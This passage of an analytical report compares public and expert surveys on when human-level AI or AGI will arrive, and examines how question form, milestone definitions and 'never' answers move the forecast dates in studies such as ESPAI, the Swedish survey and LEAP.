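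| Less than 1 year | 1–5 years | 6–10 years | 11–15 years | 16–20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 71.6% |

According to the paper's summary, respondents placed AGI beyond 20 years, but only 5.4% chose that period. The most common timeframe was 6–10 years. If we drop the "nevers", as the Sentience Institute did, the median falls in the 11–15 year period, two or three times the American figure, but this describes only the 28% of Swedes who expected such machines at all. With the "nevers" included, the median answer was "never". About 5% expected the milestone within five years, compared with roughly half of Americans in 2023 polls.

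Swedes did not dismiss AI in general. In the same survey, 82.6% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, most often within 6–10 years.

The respondents' doubts about human-level AI may come partly from the wording of the milestone. "All types of jobs" includes nursing, plumbing and other physical work, so anyone who thinks even one occupation can't be automated has reason to answer "no". Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their wording closely resembles the full automation of labour in the survey by Grace and colleagues, which experts dated to 2116. They accept that this may have made their respondents more sceptical.

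Another result supports this reading. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines that humans cannot control (33.9%) than expected machines that can do every job (28.4%). If the job question measured only expectations about machine intelligence, the order should be reversed. The result makes sense if some respondents could imagine a machine that is smarter than everyone but never learns some manual jobs, such as fitting a bathroom.

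The form of the question probably mattered as well. The Swedish survey asked for a yes or no before it asked for a date, and offered no "not sure" option. This could have a large effect, judging by the 2023 American answers about sentient AI. Only 10% of Americans answered "never" when they had to give a number of years. If everyone who chose "not sure" on the yes-or-no question had said no instead, the "no" share would have been about 62%, not far from the Swedish 72%. The two surveys asked about different milestones, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that populations with fairly similar views could produce a sceptical Swedish result and an optimistic American one.

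### Transformative AI and the missing open-ended question

All of these surveys asked what machines will be able to do. The Future of Life Institute's release puts its dates under a heading about transformative AI, but its respondents were estimating when expert-level and superhuman AI would arrive. Whether and when transformative AI will arrive is a separate question, and no representative survey appears to have asked the public for a date, either as a number or in their own words. The AI Impacts list covers 45 surveys up to January 2024, and its summaries of American polls include no such question. There is therefore no median, spread or share of "never" answers to compare with the five years.

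The nearest evidence is of two kinds, and neither is a substitute. The first is open-ended dates for other milestones. The five-year figure and the other AIMS dates are open-ended estimates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also reports an open-ended estimate, a public median of 2050 for AI that has experiences. Respondents in both surveys could give any date, and their medians were decades apart. The open-ended format therefore doesn't by itself produce short or long timelines, and it can't explain why the five-year figure is shorter than others.

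Other surveys asked about AI's effects without asking for a date. In a 2017 mail survey of 3,297 people, Northeastern University and Gallup found that 76% expected AI to fundamentally change how people work and live within ten years. In May 2023, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters how much AI would change life in the United States in the next few years; 43% said a lot, 43% said some, and 3% said not at all. That July, 70% of the registered voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll agreed that AI would bring a new revolution in technology, while 30% thought it would not make much difference.

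Such answers may not mean that the public expects transformative AI soon, because words like "fundamentally" and "revolution" cover a wide range. When the 2024 Public First poll asked Americans to compare AI with past technologies, they most often compared its importance to that of the computer or the internet. Dupont and colleagues report that they considered it less transformative than electricity or the printing press. The internet changed how people work and live, but few would call it another industrial revolution. So someone could expect human-level AI in five years and still answer "never" to a question about transformative AI.

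Pollsters have mostly used free-text questions about AI to learn how people feel. When voters in a Fox News poll gave their reactions to AI in their own words, the most common theme was fear or danger (16%), followed by general dislike (11%). A YouGov poll of 1,000 people in August 2023 found that robots were the kind of AI that first came to mind for 20%, text generation tools for 13% and chatbots for 10%. The YouGov results give some idea of what people might picture when a question doesn't define AI, but not of when they expect anything to happen.

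### The results side by side

The table lists the American and Swedish results in order of date. The five-year answer is in the row for Anthis and colleagues.

| Source | Date and sample | Milestone | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, pilot | July 2017, Americans on Mechanical Turk | Programs with the intelligence of an average human | Probability for 10, 20 and 50 years | 44%, 62%, 83% |
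| Walsh | Published 2017, 548 readers of a news article | Human-level performance across a wide range of skills | Year for 10%, 50% and 90% | 2026, 2039, 2060 |
| GovAI, main survey | June 2018, 2,000 US adults | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | Probability for 10, 20 and 50 years | 54%, 70%, 88% |
| Brookings | 2018, 2,021 people | Robots take over most human activities | Likelihood within 30 years | 52% very or somewhat likely, 25% not sure |
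| Dupont and colleagues, 2023 | March 2023, 2,052 US adults | AI "as smart as a human" | One period | Median in the 2020s or 2030s; 21% or 28% "already" |
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023, 1,099 US adults | Human-level AI, undefined | Number of years, "already" or "never" | Median five years, without "never" |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023, 1,001 US voters | AGI | Within five years or later | 54% within five years, 24% later |
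| Axios/Morning Consult | August 2023, 2,203 people | Humans unable to take back control of AI | One period, if they expected it | 65% expected it; their median was "next five years" |
| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Published May 2024, US adults | AI "as smart as a human" | One period | 55% by the end of the 2030s; 28% "already" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | June–October 2024, 1,026 Swedish adults | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | Yes or no, then one period | 13.1% within ten years; 71.6% "never" |
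| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Expert-level AI, described at length | One period, "already", "never" or "not sure" | 49% within two years |

Definitions could account for some of the spread. The Swedish milestone is among the hardest in the table and has the longest timeline, but expert-level AI is also demanding and has the shortest timeline. The form of the question could explain why Swedes said "never" so often, and perhaps why Walsh's readers gave later dates than GovAI's sample. Apart from Walsh's survey, whose readers may have come from anywhere, only one was conducted outside the United States, so little can be learned from the table about differences between countries. The date of the survey could explain why Americans gave shorter timelines after the release of ChatGPT than in 2017 and 2018, though Public First's respondents in 2023 and 2024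 are an exception if the later of its medians is right.

Comparing the surveys can't show how much each of these contributed, because the surveys differ in several ways at once. The five-year answer and the Swedish one differ in definition, form, country, year and recruitment. The Sentience Institute used opt-in panels, while the Swedish researchers drew a random sample. Swedish scepticism could explain the whole gap, but so could the severity of "all types of jobs" as a test. Measuring the effect of country would require giving Americans the Swedish questionnaire in the same months as Swedes.

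GovAI's main survey and the Brookings poll were conducted in the same country and year, so the difference between their results may come from the wording, the form or the panels. Agreement between polls is no easier to interpret. The AI Policy Institute's poll roughly matches the five-year figure, but its respondents were voters rather than all adults, and they were shown arguments about AI elsewhere in the questionnaire. If those differences pushed the answers in opposite directions, the match would be partly luck.

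AI Impacts makes the same point about American polls in general and attributes differences between similar questions to population, method, context and especially phrasing. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a literature review for GovAI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They also found a lack of high-quality tracking studies, which keep the wording constant by repeating the same questions over the years. In a split-sample experiment, both halves of a single poll share a country, date and recruitment method, so those factors can't explain differences between their answers.

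## Experiments that ask for a date or for a probability

Researchers have run split-sample experiments on two forms of timeline question. The fixed-years form asks how likely a milestone is by a given year, and the fixed-probabilities form asks when the milestone will reach a given probability, such as 50%. If people answered consistently, the two halves of the sample would give the same forecast, apart from chance.

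### The 2016 result

AI Impacts first noticed the effect while preparing and running its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Its *Chance date bias* reports that AI experts and Mechanical Turk workers both forecast later arrival when asked for the probability of arrival by a given year than when asked for the year by which that probability would reach a given level. This held for single occupations, for all current occupations together and for HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group calls this evidence "modest" and says it has not seen the same bias elsewhere.

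The form of the question also affected the answers of Mechanical Turk workers, who were not specialists, so it may affect public polls too. But the page gives no figure for the size of the effect among these workers, and people who do small paid tasks online are not a cross-section of the public.

### The same experiment in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts kept both forms in its 2022 survey (738 respondents) and its 2023 survey (2,778). According to Grace and colleagues, the fixed-years form again produced later dates in both surveys. In 2023 the software randomly assigned each researcher, with equal chances, to one form for every timing question, which avoided the confusion of switching between forms.

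The fixed-probabilities form used 10%, 50% and 90%, and the fixed-years form used 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI the last horizon was 40 years, because an earlier edition had used 40 by mistake and the researchers kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable.

Because the questionnaire was long, only 1,714 people forecast when HLMI would arrive, roughly 850 for each form of the question. The table shows when each group's average forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI.

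| Survey and form | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| 2023, fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| 2023, both forms combined | 24 | 2047 |
| 2022, both forms combined | 37 | 2060 |

The fixed-years form gave a wait of 34 years, twice the 17 years from the other form. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which attracted far more attention. The gap doesn't show that the shift was an illusion, because both editions used both forms in the same way. Grace and colleagues also note that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts is earlier than the combined forecast for 2022.

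News reports tend not to distinguish between the two forms of question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest edition, gives 2042 as the combined date from answers collected in December 2024. It describes the results of all four editions as respondents' estimates of the year in which the probability of HLMI would reach 50%. In 2023, only half of the researchers answered that kind of question, and the analysts worked out a year for the other half from the probabilities they gave.

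### One respondent under both forms

Suppose a respondent to the 2023 survey gets the fixed-probabilities form and says that HLMI is 10% likely within 5 years, 50% likely within 15 and 90% likely within 35. Her median date is her 50% answer, 15 years away, or 2038.

Now suppose she gets the fixed-years form. If she were perfectly consistent, she would give probabilities of about 31% for 10 years ahead, 65% for 20 and 94% for 40. But like many people in the real survey, she is more cautious and answers 20%, 40% and 60%. Her median, the point where she would answer 50%, therefore lies between 20 and 40 years. A straight line between those two answers puts it at 30 years.

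Grace and colleagues use a gamma curve where this example used a straight line. The curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. It starts at zero today and rises toward 100%. For a shape of 2, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × e^(−*t*/*θ*).

With *θ* = 9, this passes very close to all three of her fixed-probabilities answers. For a shape of 1 the formula is simpler:

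1 − e^(−*t*/*θ*).

With *θ* = 42, the curve gives 21%, 38% and 61% at 10, 20 and 40 years, close to her fixed-years answers of 20%, 40% and 60%. It reaches 50% after about 29 years, in 2052. The same person has therefore put HLMI in 2038 or 2052, depending on which form she got.

### How the curves become one forecast

The analysts then average everyone's curves, whichever form each person received. Here is the calculation for two people, one with each of the curves above.

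| Years ahead | Fixed-probabilities curve | Fixed-years curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 31% | 21% | 26% |
| 15 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 65% | 38% | 51% |
| 30 | 85% | 51% | 68% |
| 40 | 94% | 61% | 78% |

The average reaches 50% after a little over 19 years, earlier than the midpoint of the two medians (22 years). The 2023 survey had a smaller gap in the same direction. Its two forms gave 17 and 34 years, with a midpoint of 25.5, and its combined forecast was 24.

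The analysts also have to clean the answers. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 researchers gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though a machine built by 2033 would also have been built by 2043. The analysts removed those answers. Seven of the 196 gave probabilities that added up to 100%, which suggests that they were dividing their confidence among the three years. Other researchers, asked for a number of years, typed "2033" when they meant 10. If people who publish at leading AI conferences make these mistakes, members of the public probably will too.

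Unlike the Sentience Institute, ESPAI counts people who answer "never". When a researcher wrote "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues recorded the answer as 100 million years. Such an answer adds almost nothing to the average chance that the milestone arrives by any year that matters. If two people in a group of five say "never", the group's average can't rise above 60%, however soon the other three expect the milestone. Counting these answers therefore makes ESPAI's date later.

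Curve-fitting may make answers to the fixed-years form look later. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance in 10 years, 20% in 20 and 30% in 40. This person hasn't said when HLMI becomes more likely than not, but the fitted gamma curve still gives a date, more than 70 years away. People who get the fixed-probabilities form name a 50% date themselves. However, curve-fitting can't explain the whole effect, because the fixed-years answers were still later in AI Impacts' 2016 chart, which shows median answers without fitted curves.

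### The public's answers in both forms

The best evidence about the public comes from a survey about a different milestone. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 study that randomly split both AI researchers and American adults between the two question forms. The study asked when an AI would have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings. This differs from human-level AI because a machine might be able to do every job without feeling anything, or might have feelings but few abilities.

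The researchers recruited 838 members of the public through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and balanced them by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Twelve failed an attention check and one left before reaching it, so 825 remained. The other group was 582 AI researchers from the same list of conference authors that ESPAI used. These are the median answers.

| Question | Public | AI researchers |
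|---|---|---|
| *Fixed years:* chance that such an AI exists in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| *Fixed probabilities:* year when it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when it is 90% likely | 2075 | 2100 |

The two ways of asking gave very different answers for later dates. The typical member of the public who was asked to name a year thought such an AI 90% likely by 2075, while the typical member of the public who was asked for a probability thought it only 60% likely by 2100. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so it is very unlikely that the gap arose because one group had more people who already expected such an AI.

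The disagreement between the two forms of the question was not significant at the 50% point (p = .882). The researchers tested this by fitting a curve to each person's answers and comparing the dates at which the curves reached 50%.

| Year | Average chance, fixed-years half of the public | Average chance, fixed-probabilities half |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 34% | 18% |
| 2034 | 39% | 30% |
| 2040 | 46% | 42% |
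| 2050 | 51% | 54% |
| 2100 | 64% | 78% |

The fixed-years answers start higher and rise more slowly, so the two lines cross in the 2040s, and both reach 50% in about 2047. For the AI researchers, they reach 50% in about 2052 and 2049, a gap of three years, compared with 17 for HLMI in ESPAI. This experiment therefore did not repeat the usual effect on the median date, but it did find that the question form changes how spread out a forecast is. The fixed-years form gives a much higher chance of arrival by 2030, so whether it seems to give "later" forecasts depends on which part of the forecast a pollster reports.

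Several features of the study could explain the difference from ESPAI, and it can't separate them.

- **The years were different.** ESPAI asked about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI. This survey asked about today, 10 years ahead and 76 years ahead, which leaves a long stretch in the middle for the curves to fill in.
- **Everyone had already named a date.** Before the experiment, all respondents chose the earliest year in which an AI would more likely than not have subjective experience, from 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". If people tried to stay consistent with that answer, the two forms would give more similar results.
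- **The curves were different.** The researchers rejected ESPAI's gamma curve because two adjustable numbers often cannot match three answers. They tried four more flexible types in turn, kept the first that matched each person's answers closely, and left out the 8.9% of respondents whom none of them matched.
- **The milestone was different.** People may simply reason about machine feelings in another way than about machine skills.

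The survey also allows a rough check on which form better matched what people believed. Everyone, whichever form they received, also estimated the chance that an AI with subjective experience would never exist, and the public's average answer was 37%. The fixed-years curves give an average 64% chance of arrival by 2100, which leaves 36% for later or never. The fixed-probabilities curves leave only 22% for later and never together, well below the 37% that the public gave to "never" alone. The fixed-probabilities question had no "never" option, so a person who saw a 40% chance of such an AI never existing had no truthful answer to "in what year will it be 90% likely?" The researchers suspect that the missing option made these forecasts earlier and less reliable.

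This is evidence against using the fixed-probabilities form with people who have serious doubts, at least when it has no "never" option. It is much weaker evidence about the 50% date, where the two halves agreed. The published results also don't split the "never" answers by form, so one half may have been more sceptical than the other.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Another experiment changed how people expressed a probability, and the answers moved much further. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2023 study by the institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they gave it as "1 in X" after seeing examples of other risks, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000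 times smaller.

The original study is *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the institute, a report on a long-run forecasting tournament. Grace and colleagues say the respondents were college graduates, not forecasters or AI specialists, and that their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, which matches the factor of 750,000. But they describe the question as being about existential risk from AI, while in the forum post it is about extinction from any cause. The study may have asked both.

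The experiment changed the unit of the answer and also showed the people who answered "1 in X" the odds of other events. Five per cent and 1 in 20 are the same probability, so if only the unit had changed, the difference in answers would be a framing effect in the strict sense. But the odds of other events are information. Someone who learns how rare a lightning strike is may realise that 5% was far too high for a remote danger, or may choose a number near the examples without thinking about extinction at all. The results can't show which happened, or how much the unit would have mattered without the examples.

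In a comment on the post, a co-author of the institute's expert-panel report argued that the result shows a problem with measuring very low probabilities and shouldn't be treated as an example of framing in general. That is a fair limit on what we can infer about timelines, because timeline questions mostly ask about probabilities between 10% and 90%, where "1 in 2" and "50%" are equally easy to understand and answers have little room to differ by a factor of a million. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to their own respondents "at some scale", though expertise and mathematical training might reduce it.

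The experiment matters more for interpreting the percentages that members of the public give. Someone who types "5%" may only mean that an event is unlikely. In the subjective-experience survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that an AI with feelings already existed was 5%. That figure might have been far smaller if the survey had asked for odds and shown examples. The answers for 2034 and 2100 are nearer the middle of the scale and probably more reliable, but nobody has tried the "1 in X" form in a timeline question.

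### Can the form explain the five-year answer?

The fixed-years form, which asks for the probability that human-level AI will arrive by given years, usually produces later dates than asking for a date directly. GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans used the fixed-years form, and its average forecast still passed 50% after only eight years. The form of the question therefore can't explain that early date, and it is unlikely to be the main reason for short public timelines.

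The Sentience Institute's question used neither form, but it most resembles the 50% part of a fixed-probabilities question, since both ask for a single date. The fairest comparison is therefore with the researchers who answered in that form in 2023. Their average forecast reached 50% after 17 years, compared with the public's answer of five. If the fixed-years form had doubled the public's answer, as it did the experts', the public would have said ten years, still well short of the experts' 34. The largest measured effect of question form is therefore too small to close the gap. The definitions also differed, however, so these comparisons can't establish how much earlier the public really expected human-level AI.

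There is no good reason to apply the ESPAI ratio to the public. No one has compared the two forms with the public on human-level AI, and the only published experiment that gives the public's dates in both forms, for another milestone, found the same median in each. The form could still explain part of the differences among public surveys. If GovAI's respondents had answered in the other form and halved their wait, their date would have been four years away, very close to the Sentience Institute's five.

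No one knows which form is more accurate. AI Impacts said so about the 2016 result, and Grace and colleagues repeated it seven years later. They gave the two forms equal weight because they had no reason to prefer either. That is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the error. The combined forecast of 24 years is seven years too late if the fixed-probabilities form is right, and ten years too early if the fixed-years form is right. Adding respondents would not help, because a larger sample cancels out individual mistakes but not a tendency shared by everyone who gets the same form.

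Forecasts of nearer events could be used to test which form is more accurate. Researchers in the 2023 survey also forecast when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. Half were asked for dates and half for probabilities. They gave most of the tasks better than even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. Once enough of the forecast dates have passed, analysts can check which half came closer, although a form that works well five years ahead might still be inaccurate at thirty.

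## How the definition of the milestone moves the date

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the researchers' date for HLMI differed by 17 years depending on whether they were asked for years or for probabilities. The survey also described the milestone in two ways, and the researchers' dates for the two descriptions were 69 years apart.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers about HLMI, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group about the full automation of labour, which arrives when, "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

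| Milestone | Researchers who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour are in the wrong order if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, operates on them, writes notes and talks to their families. Once machines do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than any surgeon, they can do the whole job. A consistent forecaster who gives HLMI even odds by 2047 should therefore give the full automation of labour at least even odds by the same year. A literal reading even favours an earlier date for labour, because its definition requires only that the machines "could be built".

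According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants got the HLMI question and others got the one about labour, so no researcher had to contradict themselves to produce this gap. Because the survey assigned its questions at random, the two groups should have held similar views, and the gap must come from the questions.

The gap is ten years at the 10% level and 69 years at the 50% level. One possible reason is that the analysts average the researchers' curves. Suppose 30% of researchers think that some occupation will never be automated. The other 70% must then reach an average of 71% before the average for everyone passes 50%, and that can take them decades longer than reaching 50% themselves. A sceptical minority may therefore account for much of the 69-year gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* takes the median of the individual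 curves instead of the mean, and combines the two questions into a single estimate. It argues that publishing two separate results left room for selective interpretation, and finds that the HLMI dates have been far more widely reported than the dates for labour.

### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They point to two differences between the questions and say that people may not think of tasks and occupations as closely connected.

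One difference is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who answered about labour could allow for wars, pandemics or bans, which would make their dates later. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, or about 30% by 2037 on a straight line. They gave the full automation of labour only a 10% chance by 2037. For disruption alone to explain that difference, they would have to believe that a disaster or a ban had about a two-thirds chance of preventing an arrival otherwise due by 2037, and very few people who publish at AI conferences can be that pessimistic.

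The questions also differed in what came just before them. Researchers who were asked about labour began by forecasting when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and forecast a date for it. Finally, they forecast when every occupation would be automated.

This sequence could have affected the answers in two ways. It may have reminded people that "all occupations" includes the hardest one, since someone who has just put the last occupation 80 years away can't sensibly say that all occupations will be automatable in 25. In that case, the researchers who were asked about HLMI, who had no such reminder, may have forgotten some very hard tasks and answered too early. Alternatively, after spreading four or five occupations over several decades, people may have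 felt that the final answer should be well after all of them, whatever they believed, which would make the date for labour too late. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask some people about labour without the preceding occupations, and others about HLMI after they had named the hardest task they could think of.

People may also think of a job as more than its tasks. A worker decides what to do next, notices when something has gone wrong and takes the blame for it. This explains the gap only if researchers don't count these things as tasks, because HLMI covers "every task". In the forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a co-author of the panel's report said that the equivalence of tasks and occupations is "reasonably disputed". A critic in the same discussion attributed the gap to changing little more than one word.

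An earlier draft of the paper by Grace and colleagues suggested two further misreadings. Researchers may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they may have taken "automation" to mean that employers use the machines. The names of the milestones could encourage the first misreading, because "machine intelligence" suggests mental work and "labour" suggests physical work. Physical work does seem to affect the dates, since installing the wiring in a house is one of the few tasks in the survey that researchers did not expect to be feasible within ten years.

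Researchers in the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At the same speed, if a third of the distance took ten years, the rest would take twenty. The median of these projections was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for labour. This suggests that the HLMI date is closer to how researchers see progress in their own work. The evidence is weak, though, because each projection covers a single area, and the last area to reach human level will do so later than the typical one.

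Some summaries make the gap look easier to explain than it is. The researchers who gave the date of 2047 had read a definition of HLMI as strict as the one for labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the gap as a framing effect, but describes HLMI with Müller and Bostrom's definition, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A large gap would be reasonable under that definition, since machines should match a typical worker in most professions long before they beat everyone in all of them.

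### The gap in the latest edition

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. A gap between the two dates has appeared in all four editions of the survey.

| Edition | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
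|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 56-year gap is the smallest so far, but it has not narrowed in proportion. Researchers put HLMI 24 years away and the automation of every occupation 93 years away in 2023, and 18 and 74 years away in 2024, so the second milestone was about four times as far off in both editions. Portfolio reports that the survey team still finds the size of the difference unclear and thinks that definitions and the way of asking each contribute to it. The gap has appeared in four editions, so it is very unlikely to be an accident of one sample, but these editions cannot explain it because that requires changing one feature of the questions at a time.

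### A definition of AGI that a panel will judge

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

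Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this if it happened at all. This is only an indirect estimate of when such a system would exist. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and the year 2047.

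| | HLMI in the expert survey | AGI in LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times human labour |
| What must happen | Machines can do the work | A product is on sale and most panelists agree that it qualifies |
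| 50% date | 2047 (asked in 2023), 2042 (asked in 2024) | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP's milestone excludes plumbing, nursing and all other physical work, and it allows a machine that costs more than a person. Both differences should make it easier to reach than HLMI, yet LEAP's experts put it eight years later than the researchers surveyed in December 2024 put HLMI. Some of the gap could come from the requirement that a product be on sale and persuade a majority of panelists, from the different mix of people, or from the different form of question. The comparison still suggests that forecasters don't work out a date from the items in a definition, because if they did, removing all physical labour should have made a visible difference.

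The experts' years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which matters when comparing them with other estimates. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' medians together imply roughly a 40% chance of agreed AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance would reach 50% around 2057, if it rises steadily between the years they gave. This conversion is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers, but leaving out the 20% makes the date earlier, as does leaving out people who answer "never" in the American survey.

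A footnote in the post gives a second definition of AGI, a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best performer in an occupation may be far better than someone at the 90th percentile, but the vast majority of tasks need not include some from every occupation. Anyone who quotes the post's 2050 date therefore has to choose which definition to attach to it.

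The institute's text gives no public date for AGI, but it does give one for a narrower achievement, an AI that completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The public's median for this was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The pattern seems to be general, since Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. This is the reverse of what Walsh and GovAI found, and of what the five-year answer suggests. LEAP's public respondents may differ from those in the other surveys. People may also judge a specific achievement by how hard it is, but "human-level" AI by how impressive AI already seems.

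LEAP's experts also forecast the effects of AI on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is reserved for events such as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's, whereas the experts' medians for AGI imply a chance of about 20% by 2039. One figure is an average and the other comes from medians, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. But a higher chance for the impact than for AGI makes sense if experts think AI can change society enormously before most of them would call it AGI.

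### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, included a question that caused an argument about its wording and definitions. Panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

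The institute first published the answers as probabilities, announcing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected to this for several reasons.

One objection was that the announcement left out the words "best matching". A 23% chance that the rapid scenario is the closest of the three is a much weaker claim than a 23% chance that it comes true. The rapid scenario could be the closest even if AI has not written a single prize-worthy novel. If progress stalls after 2025, the slow scenario is still the closest, although almost nothing in it has happened.

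A more technical objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030 answers 23%, but sees no chance that the rapid scenario will win the vote. Another panelist thinks there is a 46% chance that half of the panel will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. This person's average prediction is also 23%, despite their very different beliefs. The share and the probability are equal only for someone who expects either everyone or nobody on the panel to choose "rapid".

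The post mainly criticized the scenarios. The slow scenario already includes AI that can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person around eight hours, AI-made songs as good as a major label's, and household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. The post called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", which is an exaggeration, since in the same scenario human researchers still make nearly all the breakthroughs and writers must rework AI's full-length novels. But it was reasonable to object that respondents had no option for little or no progress, and that the slowest scenario may have pulled their estimates toward its pace. The critic later added that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until the middle of 2032, after the date set for the slow scenario.

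A co-author of the LEAP report replied, noting that forum posts by people at the institute are not its official position. He defended the set of scenarios as a compromise, because adding more would lengthen the survey and longer surveys get worse answers. He argued that the panelists could understand that "best matching" includes worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions cover the extremes better. He reported that some people took the opposite view to the critic's, that the slow scenario had already been achieved. Asking what the panel will say is also practical, because there is no official record of "the general level of AI progress" and a future vote gives the institute a result for scoring and rewarding forecasts.

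He accepted that the published results needed the "best matching" qualification, but at first he still defended presenting them as probabilities. By 2 December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result, and it now reports that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. It made the same change to its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

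The correction settles the argument about reporting, but not whether the slow scenario pulled the answers toward faster progress, because every panelist saw the same three descriptions. Testing that would require giving a random half of the panel a set that includes stagnation. The co-author said that LEAP was running experiments on framing and would publish more about them. The AGI question of spring 2026 also depends on a future vote, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a probability.

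### Two kinds of general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus uses lists of tests, rather than votes or general descriptions, in its two best-known questions about AGI. Its question on the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a conversation test and a test of language understanding, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn to play an old video game. Its question on the first "general AI system" requires the system to pass a longer conversation test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, show broad academic knowledge and programming skill, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

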